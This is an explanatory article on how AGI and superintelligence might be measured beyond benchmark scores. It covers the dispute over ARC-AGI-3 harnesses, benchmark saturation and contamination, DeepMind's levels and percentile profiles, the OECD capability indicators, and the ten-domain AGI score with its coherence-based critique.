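# Measures of AGI and Superintelligence Beyond Benchmark Scores

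## Why benchmark scores do not settle whether AI has reached human level

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans across virtually all domains, not just a few such as chess. Neither definition includes a unit of measurement. Researchers mostly track progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks with a scoring rule, such as a hundred physics questions with one point for each right answer. A system can do very well on such a test and still fail at much of what people do, so researchers, companies and forecasters have proposed other measures, including blind comparisons with professionals, the share of paid work that AI can do, and profits.

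In September 2026, people publicly disputed whether a benchmark score could show that AI had reached human level. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The non-profit ARC Prize Foundation tested Astra in two ways on ARC-AGI-3, its benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% one way and 99.9% the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and he closed the briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition. Some coverage presented his opinion as the company's. Franzen (2026), for example, wrote in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI considered Astra the likely start of AGI. But Business Standard's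 *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that OpenAI made no such formal claim in its launch materials.

ARC Prize described Astra as a step change in what leading models can do, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation had warned when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. It now added that the benchmark's games have deterministic rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the world.

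Other executives used the term AGI loosely or distrusted it. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called Astra AGI, although he had already declared AGI achieved in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days before the launch.

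### One model, two harnesses

An ARC-AGI-3 game comes without instructions. The player, human or AI, has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and seeing what changes on a grid. The score compares the number of actions the AI needs with the number people needed, so a system that finishes a level after many wasted actions gets less credit than one that quickly works out what to do.

To play such a game, a language model needs other software to pass it each frame, send its moves back to the game and supply any record of earlier turns it can consult. Researchers call this software a harness, and it gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test.

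OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) measured the harness's effect on scores. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced truncation with compaction, which summarizes older material. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to about a sixth. ARC Prize replied that it tests models without provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair (The Decoder, *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*).

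By Astra's launch ARC Prize had decided to report both kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compacts long conversations. ARC Prize tried Astra at six settings of reasoning effort, with these scores and total costs (to the nearest thousand dollars):

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
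|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* observed that Astra scored 34 points higher in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in its best Standard run. The article also corrected a comparison that spread widely after the launch, 99.9% for Astra against 7.8% for Sol, because Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large gain.

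Which score to use depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is better for ranking models from rival companies because every model faces the same interface. For comparing Astra with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, since human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under Standard conditions, where the model must decide what to write down. This is a reasonable requirement for a general system, but it tests note-taking as well as the ability to learn a new game.

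### How scores expire and mislead

A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark from the research institute Epoch AI, became saturated in little more than a year. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports a best score of about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025. Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

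Those two percentages come from different versions of the test. The launch version had 50 problems, and Astra was tested on a corrected set of 43. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the corrections addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The progress is far too large for the corrections to explain, but small differences between models' scores on the old version were partly noise.

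ARC-AGI-3 has since become saturated too. ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026 include 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These scores show that all three systems can handle the benchmark's games, but they no longer show how far any of them could go beyond the games or which would go furthest.

Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model has seen the test material, or something close to it, during training, so that a good score may reflect recall. OpenAI worried about this with ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks, so it built a second set from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra's score fell from 100% on the original set to 39.0% on the newer one, and Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. Some of the drop may come from harder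 problems, so it does not measure recall alone, but Astra's perfect score on the older set was clearly a poor guide to its performance on new material.

Benchmarks sometimes mark correct answers as wrong. In SWE-bench Verified, models repair faults in real software projects, and automatic tests determine whether each repair counts. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* (The Decoder) covers an audit that OpenAI published in February 2026. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the whole set, and found that at least 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or roughly a sixth of the benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This contamination raises scores while the faulty tests lower them, but the two effects can't be assumed to cancel. Epoch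 AI (2026), in *SWE-bench Verified*, now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

Psychologists would say SWE-bench Verified has a problem with construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A test case that rejects correct code partly measures whether a programmer happened to solve the problem the way the test's writer expected. Construct validity can also fail when the scoring is perfect. ARC Prize counted Astra's moves accurately, but the count is much stronger evidence about learning small closed games than about running a clinic or settling a lawsuit.

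Inferring broad ability from success at one task is often safe with people, because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who can prove a hard theorem can usually learn a puzzle game. AI abilities are more jagged, meaning that a system can be superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy. OpenAI gave the example of Sol, which had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's games. The harness accounts for a good part of that contrast, but even with OpenAI's preferred settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester.

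### Why definitions of AGI differ

The working definition of AGI leaves three words open: "matches", "humans" and "broad". People fill them in according to what they want to know.

Cognitive definitions describe a system's abilities. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, while another proposal scores systems on ten domains taken from human intelligence testing. Economic definitions are based on output. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", so how quickly a system learns a puzzle game hardly matters if it can do the jobs. Pass-or-fail definitions specify a demanding feat in advance, and a system qualifies if it achieves that feat. These definitions suit forecasters, who need a question with a yes or no answer.

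Astra's efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 is directly relevant to ARC Prize's definition, but only for one kind of skill. Its 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows, is better evidence under the charter's definition, but still falls far short of measuring how much of the work in an economy it can do. Brockman and ARC Prize could therefore accept every number in the table above and still disagree about AGI.

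### Five choices behind every yardstick

Anyone who designs a measure of human-level AI has to choose which tasks to include, which humans to compare the AI with, how to combine the results, how much time, money and equipment to allow, and who judges.

The choice of tasks can almost entirely determine the result. ARC Prize limited its games to core knowledge, the basic understanding people have without special schooling, so that expertise would give little advantage. OpenAI's launch table instead covers professional and scientific work, and Astra's scores there range from 100% on ExploitBench to 37.1% on GeneBench Pro, a biology test. Reporting only the highest scores would make the technology seem complete.

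A human baseline is the measured performance of a specified group of people on the same tasks as the AI, under stated conditions. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the general public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. Its baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. Because this excludes people who failed, the baseline is stricter than a typical person's performance. This helps explain how ARC Prize can say that humans can solve 100% of the games while OpenAI puts the average tester's score at 48%.

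Human parity means performing at least as well as a human baseline on specified tasks. Astra, at maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, so ARC Prize says it has passed human parity in action efficiency. That claim is accurate only if it is limited to action efficiency. It also depends on who set the baseline. If ARC Prize had recruited professional puzzle designers, the same play by Astra might have fallen short of parity.

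The way results are combined can change how models rank. OpenAI reports the highest score a model reached on each test at any effort level, which favours a model whose best setting varies from test to test. Composite indices, which merge many tests into one number, also depend on how each test is weighted. Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by almost ten points on FrontierMath Tier 4, but in OpenAI's table it trails 61.2 to 65.7 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Days later the index moved to a new version, and *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported both models at 53.

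Giving AI systems and people equal time, money and tools is harder than it sounds. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed, which works out at about $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses. It also calculated the cost of only the energy a brain uses, at electricity prices, and got 0.067 cents per game. The two estimates of human cost differ by a factor of about 19,000, so whether AI is cheaper than a person can depend entirely on which estimate is used. Tools are also hard to equalise. In a further trial with a harness called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code, and it built maze solvers and planners for individual games, while the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, and keeps it separate from the controlled comparison with people.

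The judge of an AI's work may be a program, a panel of experts, a paying customer or the company that made the model. In ARC-AGI-3, the game registers whether a level is complete, which leaves little room for opinion. OpenAI ran the evaluations of its own models in the launch table, some of them on internal tasks that outsiders cannot inspect. No program can reliably grade open-ended work such as a legal memorandum or a building design, so the measure depends on people whose standards differ and who may prefer polish to substance. Someone must also decide what total would amount to AGI, and Brockman left that decision to Astra's users.

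## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI and human-percentile profiles

Google DeepMind has proposed rating AI by percentile, the percentage of a group of people whom a system outperforms. Its researchers published a grid of levels in 2023. In March 2026, another DeepMind team, including three of the same authors, published a method for measuring ten mental abilities separately. The grid compares AI with people who are skilled at a task, while the newer method compares it with adults in general, so a system can reach the 50th percentile under one but not the other.

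### The 2023 grid of levels

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, the paper that introduced the "Levels of AGI", rate systems on performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it performs that well. A narrow system has a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The grid includes these examples:

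| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, IBM's Watson | None yet |
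| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet; this would be ASI |

"Skilled adults" are adults who have the skill a task needs. For example, Morris and colleagues would compare an AI's English writing only with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English.

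A general system reaches a level by meeting that level's threshold on most cognitive tasks. Let p(t) be the percentage of adults skilled at task t whom the system outperforms. The system reaches a level with threshold θ if p(t) ≥ θ on at least a share q of the tasks in a suitable benchmark. Morris and colleagues specify θ but leave q open. They expect q to be very high but probably not 100%, since people are generally intelligent without being good at everything.

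The choice of q can move a system by two levels. Suppose a system is at the 95th percentile on 85% of the tasks and at the 20th percentile on the rest. It is an Expert AGI if q is 80%, but only an Emerging AGI if q is 90%. AI abilities are uneven enough that real systems could easily have results like these.

"Levels of AGI" classed ChatGPT, Bard and Llama 2 as Emerging AGI as of September 2023. It rated such systems Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and tasks requiring factual accuracy. The mathematics rating is plainly out of date, given GPT-6 Astra's results on FrontierMath. But the grid can't be used to determine which level Astra has reached, because the 2023 ratings were approximate judgements and the paper did not propose a benchmark to replace them.

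The grid is more useful for classifying definitions of AGI. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI matches many earlier definitions, including one from co-author Shane Legg, who describes AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can. They place OpenAI's definition, which concerns most economically valuable work, two levels higher, at Exceptional.

A system's level does not depend on whether it has been adopted. "Levels of AGI" measures potential rather than deployment, so a system that could do a job qualifies even if the law keeps it out of that job. The paper uses a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from AI as a tool to AI as an independent agent, and notes that people may sensibly choose to give a very capable system little autonomy.

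### How the 2026 framework builds a profile

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, set out how to build the kind of test that the grid lacked. Drawing on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science, they divide cognition into ten faculties. (These differ from the ten domains of the AGI score based on human intelligence testing, a separate proposal.)

| Faculty | What it covers |
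|---|---|
| Perception | Extracting and processing sensory information |
| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills through experience, study or instruction |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions by applying logical principles |
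| Metacognition | Knowing one's own thought processes, and monitoring and controlling them |
| Executive functions | Planning, holding back impulses and switching between approaches |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions to problems in particular domains |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding appropriately |

The last two are composites, which require several of the other faculties at once.

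Testing starts with the AI system, which attempts a range of tasks for each faculty, including some that isolate that faculty as far as possible. The tasks should be held out, or kept private, so that no model can have trained on the answers. An independent party should audit both the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, since a quirk of one format can raise or lower scores for reasons unrelated to the faculty. Some should be easy for people but hard for AI.

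A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want to capture a wide range of human ability while keeping the comparison relevant to real-world situations, which often require knowledge that people acquire by adulthood and through schooling. They do not specify which country or countries the sample should represent.

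The last step is to give each person, and the AI, one score per faculty. The simplest way is to add up the task results. Item response theory, a statistical method that accounts for how hard each question is, may give a more reliable score. The AI's percentile is then the percentage of people whose score it beats. If it outscores 640 of 1,000 people on memory, it is at the 64th percentile. Repeating this for every faculty gives a profile of ten percentiles.

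Burnell and colleagues interpret three such profiles. A system below the median person on even one faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real situations. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample and will probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from that last profile, because only about ten people in a sample of 1,000 score above the 99th percentile, and the result would depend heavily on who those ten were.

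None of these profiles is an official pass mark for AGI. The paper's firmest claim is that a system that lags behind people on any one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, however strong it is elsewhere. This is stricter in one respect than the 2023 grid, which required systems to reach a threshold on only most tasks. DeepMind's new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, acknowledged in a November 2026 interview that AGI has no universally agreed definition, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*.

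### Tests since March 2026

The framework's profiles describe hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues did not think existing benchmarks were good enough to profile a real one, because many are public and coverage of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition has large gaps.

To fill these gaps, DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle ran a contest with $200,000 in prizes. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) invited entrants to build tests of those four faculties and of executive functions between 17 March and 16 April.

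One of the winners for executive functions was Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, an account by one of its creators, describes the Farm Games, in which a player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through, so the player may have to abandon a plan. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote that building the farm had been a critical mistake, but kept building it even though it could no longer finish in time. This is a recognisable planning failure, which is more informative than a low score alone. However, only five people tried the games, and all of them found them easy. Percentiles based on such a small sample can only move in steps of 20.

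Another entrant tested planning with staff rosters. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) reports scores from 0 to 100, based on a comparison with the best possible roster, which optimisation software supplies. The mean score across all models fell from 81.5 on small rosters to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest average, with 100.0 on small rosters and 53.8 on large ones. The scores show that planning deteriorates as the problem grows, but they are not human percentiles. A score of 53.8 might be better than most people could manage by hand, since the largest roster had 3,360 slots to fill.

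The judging attracted criticism too. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that Hacker News commenters accused one prizewinning entry of being AI-generated. The accusation is weak evidence about the entry's quality, and a prize does not replace the independent audit that Burnell and colleagues want. As of late November 2026, nobody appears to have published a ten-faculty profile of a real AI system.

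### Skilled adults or adults in general

Both DeepMind papers use percentiles, so the change of reference group between 2023 and 2026 is easy to miss. Suppose we ask an AI system to find the errors in a company's accounts, and give the same task to 1,000 adults with at least an upper secondary education and to 100 practising accountants. The system outperforms 800 of the adults but only 30 of the accountants.

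Against the general sample the system is at the 80th percentile, comfortably above the median. Against practitioners it is at the 30th, so it falls short of the 2023 threshold for Competent performance. It passes one standard and fails the other with exactly the same work. (The 2026 framework would combine this task with others before computing a percentile, but if the other tasks showed the same split, so would the faculty.)

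The gap is wider for rarer skills. If 2% of a sample can read Japanese, an AI that can barely follow a Japanese picture book outperforms roughly 98% of the sample, but it would rank near the bottom among people who read Japanese.

Even Morris and colleagues did not always compare systems with skilled adults. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better images than most people can draw. Their own rule required comparing it with people who can draw, and its trouble with hands and lettering would have mattered more in a comparison with illustrators.

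A general sample makes sense for some of the ten faculties. Nobody practises attention as a profession, and almost everyone has some ability to plan or to remember a list, so it is hard to say who the "skilled adults" would be. A general sample is harder to justify for problem solving, which the framework defines in terms of particular domains, and for the part of memory that covers knowledge of the world. It is probably the right sample for judging whether AI has the mental range of an ordinary adult, but the resulting percentile is of very little use to a firm deciding whether it could rely on AI instead of its accountants. Burnell and colleagues accept something close to this when they say that anyone deploying a system in a specific setting must also test it on the actual work.

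### Objections to the profiles

Human faculties may be the wrong categories for what machines can do. Researchers have studied abilities such as "memory" and "reasoning" in people for decades, but nobody has shown that an AI's abilities divide in the same way. The Turn Bench account raises this doubt about its own test and suggests that machine abilities may need new terms. Morris and colleagues had also warned in 2023 that tests from human psychology might lack construct validity when applied to computers.

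Burnell and colleagues concede that some aspects of human cognition are probably irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as generating images directly. Language models also take in text without seeing it, which has no human equivalent. Burnell and colleagues respond that the framework concerns what a system can accomplish, not how, and that they intend the list as a starting point for revision.

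This seems to answer only half the objection. A list of human abilities is a reasonable checklist for whether AI can do what people can, however the AI works internally. But the profile is also meant to show where a system will struggle, so its scores must predict performance outside the test. Burnell and colleagues say there are good theoretical reasons to expect that they will, but that the empirical work remains to be done.

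Averages and medians can also hide the failures that matter most. Suppose a system scores 95 out of 100 on four reasoning tests and 5 on a fifth. Its average is 77, which might well beat the median person's, even though it can hardly solve the fifth kind of problem. A month before the framework came out, Demis Hassabis, then head of DeepMind, said that models good enough to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad still made elementary mathematical mistakes (Observer, *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs*, 2026). A single percentile for problem solving could hide this unevenness.

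*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a stricter rule, under which a system's score for a family of abilities is its lowest score on any set of tests in that family. The system in the example would get 5 instead of 77. This rule exposes weaknesses, but one set of faulty questions, like those in SWE-bench Verified, could give a good system a low score.

Burnell and colleagues' approach captures the top of human ability better than it captures a system's worst failures. Their profiles show where a system falls in the whole human distribution, so readers can look beyond the median to the 99th percentile. They also considered requiring a system to match the best person in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They warn that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, and they want every score to come with an estimate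 of uncertainty. Such estimates help, but they don't reveal a consistent weakness within a faculty. Publishing the results for each task alongside the ten percentages would expose those weaknesses.

Tools raise a different problem, because if an AI can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures searching rather than memory. Burnell and colleagues still favour testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts fit together and because people will use the whole system. They admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how large this effect can be.

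Their remedy is to decide test by test which tools to allow, and to give the human participants the same tools as the AI. Equal access makes the comparison fairer but doesn't restore the original test, because a test no longer measures memory if everyone can search the internet. Morris and colleagues had left the question open in 2023, suggesting that the answer depends on the task. They said that to judge whether a self-driving car is safe enough, one might compare it with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative.

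### The OECD's described levels

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rates AI using levels that experts describe in words, rather than percentiles. Its AI Capability Indicators, explained in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, are nine scales for abilities such as language, social interaction and creativity, and they cover robots as well as software. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search, and level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably.

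A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts use good tests where they exist and their own judgement elsewhere. This lets the OECD rate abilities that have no proper test yet, which the DeepMind framework can't do. Policymakers can also understand a description of what AI does at level 3 more easily than a percentile on an unfamiliar task. But the ratings depend on which experts do the judging and how they interpret the descriptions.

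The OECD criticises DeepMind's definition of superhuman AGI, "outperforms 100% of humans", as abstract and hard to measure in practice. This is a fair criticism, since no one can test every human. But the OECD's own scales, which describe each level in words, also require choosing a reference group. The OECD acknowledges that some of its scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so the same level on two scales may represent quite different achievements.

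The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. However, the ratings describe the state of the art across the field, not any one system, so nine specialised systems could in principle each earn one of the top ratings without any single system having all the abilities. A DeepMind profile avoids this problem by testing one system on everything.

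The published OECD ratings date from November 2024, so they do not cover Astra or its contemporaries. The OECD planned its first regular update for the start of 2026, along with a monthly survey of experts. It also intends to identify levels that lack adequate tests and to start developing new tests in 2027.

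## The ten-domain AGI score based on human intelligence testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scored two AI systems on its own ten domains, five months before DeepMind published its ten faculties. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, received an "AGI score" of 27%, and GPT-5, released in 2025, received 57%. A score of 100% would count as AGI.

"A Definition of AGI" defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities have at least the breadth ("versatility") and depth ("proficiency") of a well-educated adult's. The comparison is with a single adult, not the combined knowledge of all well-educated adults, and it excludes physical skills and specialist professional know-how.

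### From human test scores to ten domains

The ten domains come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. Researchers derived it from about a century of test results using factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few abilities that could explain many test scores.

Suppose a thousand people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. Those who do well on vocabulary tend to do especially well on general knowledge, and those who do well on mental rotation tend to do especially well on paper folding. In a factor analysis, two abilities would account for this pattern, verbal knowledge and visual processing. But people who are good with words also tend to be somewhat better than average with shapes, so a second round of analysis would reveal a more general ability behind both.

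CHC theory has three layers, with dozens of narrow abilities such as associative memory at the bottom, broad abilities such as visual processing in the middle, and general intelligence, or *g*, at the top. People who score well on one ability tend to score well on the others, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow CHC theory, openly or implicitly, although some psychologists dispute parts of it.

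Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of the total score, and divided each domain's ten points among smaller abilities. On-the-spot reasoning, for example, has four points for induction, two for deduction, two for theory of mind (working out what other people know or believe), one for planning and one for adaptation. In a typical adaptation test, the player sorts cards by an unstated rule, with only "right" or "wrong" as feedback. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and nothing for adaptation, so it got 7 out of 10.

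Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples, and anyone can then score a system by hand using the best tests available. They usually treat a good result on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient for full marks. They also advise assessors to reword questions or write similar ones, in case a developer has trained its model on the originals. This should make the score harder to game than a fixed benchmark, but two assessors may give the same system different totals.

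GPT-5's score of 57% means that it earned 57 of the 100 points on the checklist, not that it outperformed 57% of people. A person with a college degree could still score below 100%, since full marks require mastery in every domain.

### Domain scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5

Each domain is worth ten points:

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
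| Reading and writing | Recognising words, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from recent experience | 0 | 0 |
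| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling stored knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5's 30-point lead over GPT-4 is spread unevenly across the ten domains, three of which show no improvement. Reading and writing, mathematics, and on-the-spot reasoning account for 17 of the points, and vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero, account for another 10.

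One of the three is speed. Both models could read, write and calculate quickly, but they scored no points on the other seven measures, which include reaction time and moving a mouse pointer. GPT-5 handled images and sound slowly and often took a long time to think. Memory retrieval also stayed at 4. Both models could quickly produce ideas from what they knew, but they made up facts so often that they got none of the four points for avoiding hallucinations.

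Both models scored zero on all three parts of long-term memory storage. To test this, an assessor might introduce someone to the AI and ask for the person's name the next day, or ask how a draft novel from the previous day's conversation ended. GPT-5 could hold a text in working memory during a conversation, and it knew a great deal from its training. But it could not add to that knowledge from experience, so it had to relearn the context in each new interaction. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia and consider it perhaps the most significant obstacle to AGI.

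On 19 August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no scores for 2026 models have turned up elsewhere. GPT-5's 57% is therefore not a current estimate for the best AI. GPT-6 Astra's results on puzzle games and mathematics justify only a small update to that figure, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics and could gain only three more points in reasoning. Most of the points GPT-5 missed were in memory, vision, hearing and speed. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year, but without new scores nobody can tell how much of the gap has closed.

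### How an average hides a weak domain

Adding up the points amounts to taking the arithmetic mean of ten percentages, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. Suppose a system scores 90 in nine domains and 10 in the last. There are at least three reasonable ways to average its scores:

| Mean | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | (9 × 90 + 10) ÷ 10 | 82 |
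| Geometric | Tenth root of (90⁹ × 10) | 72 |
| Harmonic | 10 ÷ (9/90 + 1/10) | 50 |

The harmonic mean is so much lower because it adds up the reciprocals of the scores, and the reciprocal of the one weak score, 1/10, is as large as the other nine combined. If the weak score were zero, the geometric and harmonic means would also be zero, while the arithmetic mean would be 81.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is too generous, because a complex system can do only as much as its weakest essential part allows. Someone with no long-term memory can't compensate by being excellent at algebra. Since there is no obvious single alternative, Fourati averages over a whole family of means. For n domain scores s₁ to sₙ, the family is:

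Mₚ = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) ÷ n]^(1/p)

Mₚ is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. As p falls further below −1, Mₚ approaches the lowest score. The coherence-based measure is the average of Mₚ over p from −1 to 1, or ½∫Mₚdp. For the system with nine scores of 90 and one of 10, it is about 70.

Fourati's figures for the two OpenAI models are much lower than their AGI scores:

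| Model | Arithmetic (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric (p = 0) | p = −0.5 | Harmonic (p = −1) | Coherence-based measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(The 58% is an earlier total for GPT-5. Using the current 57% would lower the coherence-based figure by only about half a point.)

GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, which would normally make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing every zero with one-millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If the floor were 1% of full marks, its geometric mean would be 39% and its coherence-based score would be about 36% instead of 24%. No existing memory test could distinguish a hundredth of an educated adult's ability from a millionth, so 24% is far less exact than it looks.

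The measure is also extremely sensitive to progress in the weakest domain. Fourati imagines a successor that scores 30% for memory storage but otherwise matches GPT-5. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, to 61%, while the coherence-based score would more than double, to about 55%. The larger increase would be reasonable if a little long-term memory transformed what the system could do, but this is an assumption built into the formula, and the calculation is not evidence for it.

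Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that GPT-5 scored about 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC Prize puzzles, and that GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a hard reasoning test. These scores are closer to 24% and 7% than to 58% and 27%. But this is weak evidence because the tests differ in difficulty, and a harder set of puzzles would have lowered GPT-5's score without making the model any less general. When Fourati applied the same formula to 17 ordinary benchmarks, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 67%, mainly because the benchmarks did not test the kind of memory that GPT-5 lacked. Fourati accepts that such a percentage can measure progress towards AGI only if the tests cover every essential ability.

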